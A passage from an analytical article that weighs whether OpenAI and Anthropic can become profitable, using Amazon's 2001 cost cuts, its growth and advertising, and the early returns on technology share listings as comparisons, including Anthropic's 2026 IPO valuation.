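| Cost halves, price stays the same | $1.00 | $0.285 | $0.715 | 72% |
| Cost and price both halve | $0.50 | $0.285 | $0.215 | 43% |

If competition halves the price as well, the company has to sell twice as many tasks to earn the same gross profit. It may manage that, because people use AI more when it is cheaper. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter of 2026 after what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts, though new models and a push into AI agents also contributed (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

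Higher margins alone would not have made OpenAI profitable in 2025. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44% and said it had to reach 70% to justify a $2 trillion valuation. With a 70% gross margin in 2025, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of about $17 billion. To break even at that margin with its other costs unchanged, it would have needed $38 billion in revenue. Its revenue reached that annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, but by then its total costs had grown to at least $23 billion a quarter.

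### How easily can customers leave?

Shoppers could easily leave Amazon in 2001 because they had no contract, and Amazon did not launch its Prime membership until 2005. It kept them with its prices, range and delivery, and it was also lucky that many of its online rivals closed.

AI customers can switch easily too. Rolfes told Morningstar that there is "always a back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI". In June, PitchBook (2026) was more confident about Anthropic, giving it the highest score for revenue quality among the five AI companies it compared, partly because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses. PitchBook reasoned that contracts keep business customers in place, while consumers stay only out of habit. It estimated that existing customers were spending 40% more than a year earlier.

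The prospectus later put that figure at about 900%, far above PitchBook's estimate. But many of these customers pay by usage without a long-term contract, so they stay mainly because the product is useful. They could quickly cut their spending if a competitor offered something better.

Most of Anthropic's large customers also became large only recently. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, Tully reports. About 250 spent more than $10 million each, according to Rijo. Few of them have been customers during a recession or a long period when Anthropic's models were behind its competitors', so their loyalty is hard to judge.

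OpenAI also faces different rivals than Amazon did. The crash of 2000 and 2001 removed many of Amazon's online competitors because they depended on new money from investors. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits. If investors stopped funding AI companies, OpenAI would suffer before Google did and could be forced out of the market, as many of Amazon's rivals were.

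### Could the companies cut spending and keep their customers?

Amazon's cuts in 2001 are the best test of whether its losses were a choice. Its running costs had exceeded its gross profit by $317 million, and closing that gap by cuts alone would have meant reducing those costs by a third. Amazon reduced them by 13% and its gross profit rose by 22%, which shrank the gap to $45 million in a year.

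Amazon kept its customers while it cut costs. Its sales grew in 2001 and rose by 26% in 2002. Shoppers had little reason to notice that it had closed a warehouse in Georgia or moved to cheaper computer systems, and in early 2002 it began offering free delivery on orders over $99.

OpenAI would need far deeper cuts than Amazon made. To break even in 2025 without more revenue, it would have had to cut 79% of its costs other than those of serving customers. If it had instead cut those costs by 13% and increased gross profit by 22%, as Amazon did, its operating loss would have fallen from $20.9 billion to about $16 billion.

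It would also be harder for OpenAI to make cuts that customers did not notice. Removing its entire marketing and administration budgets would have saved $7.3 billion in 2025, about a third of the operating loss. Part of the marketing budget probably pays for the computing behind the free version of ChatGPT, so even that cut would have affected users. The rest of the savings would have had to come from research, and an AI developer that stopped training new models would soon be selling an outdated product. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said the company could break even if it wanted to, but on the 2025 figures that would have meant becoming much smaller.

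Anthropic is in a much better position. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of its costs, so it could have broken even with a smaller cost cut than Amazon made in 2001. It made an operating profit in the second quarter while its revenue more than doubled. But it could not easily make deep cuts, because so much of its future spending is under contract. In 2001 Amazon could stop opening warehouses, and giving up leases cost it $87 million, or 3% of that year's sales.

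### Can faster growth or advertising make up the difference?

Anthropic is growing faster than Amazon did in any year except 1996, Amazon's first full year, when its sales rose from about $0.5 million to $16 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, while Amazon's sales grew ninefold in 1997.

OpenAI is growing more slowly than Anthropic but much faster than Amazon did at a similar size. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 to $13.1 billion, while Amazon's sales grew 39% in 2007 to $14.8 billion.

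Fast growth makes it easier to cover fixed costs, which is a good reason to take the AI companies' prospects seriously. But it leads to profit only if costs grow more slowly than revenue. Webvan's sales rose from $13 million in 1999 to $178 million in 2000, partly because it bought a rival, HomeGrocer, and its net loss tripled. Anthropic's growth reduced its losses in early 2026, but in the third quarter costs rose by more than revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

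OpenAI also hopes to earn money from people who do not pay for ChatGPT, and it began testing advertisements in early 2026. Amazon is an encouraging precedent, because long after its first profit it built an advertising business that had sales of $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Showing an advertisement with an answer adds very little cost, so most of the revenue could go towards the cost of answering free users.

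OpenAI's operating loss was running at about $54 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. To cover that loss with advertising alone, OpenAI would need an advertising business more than two thirds the size of Amazon's, even if the advertising cost nothing to sell. It would compete for advertisers with Google and Meta, and some users might switch to a chatbot without advertisements. If subscriptions and business sales keep growing, advertising could also be useful without covering the whole loss.

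### A profitable company can be a bad investment

Amazon's shareholders had very different results depending on when they bought. The table uses prices adjusted for the share splits of 1998 and 1999.

| Bought | Price | Value at the end of 2003 | Value at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing, May 1997 | $1.50 | 35 times the price paid | 90 times |
| At the highest close, December 1999 | about $107 | 0.5 times | 1.3 times |
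| At the end of 2001 | about $11 | 4.9 times | 12 times |

An investor who bought Amazon shares at their highest close in 1999, expecting the company to become profitable, was right but had still lost half their money by the end of its first profitable year. The shares did not return to that price until October 2009. By the end of that year, the investor had earned about 2% a year over the decade.

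Apple was another great company whose early buyers often did poorly. According to Ritter, its shares rose about 30% on their first day and then mostly trailed the market for two decades. Colliander also cites Ritter's finding that newly listed companies valued at more than 40 times their sales trailed the market by 58 percentage points over three years.

Anthropic falls into that group. Its offer price of $83 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 42 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. The comparison may be too harsh, because its revenue was growing so quickly that the valuation was only about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

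Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which raised the company's value to almost $1.8 trillion. If in ten years it earned $100 billion a year, more than Amazon's net income in 2025, and investors valued it at 25 times those earnings, it would be worth $2.5 trillion. Someone who bought at that first closing price would have earned less than 4% a year, not counting dividends or the effect of any new shares.

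Share prices in the first few months after a company lists are a poor guide to how it will do. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, looked at six of the largest technology listings since 2012. Six months after listing, Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake and Rivian were trading below their first-day close, and only the chip designer Arm had risen. Facebook was already profitable when it listed and later earned far more.

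Investors can also make money on a company that never makes a profit. People who bought eToys shares at the $20 offer price in May 1999 and sold them at the end of the first day received about $76 a share. The company went bankrupt less than two years later.
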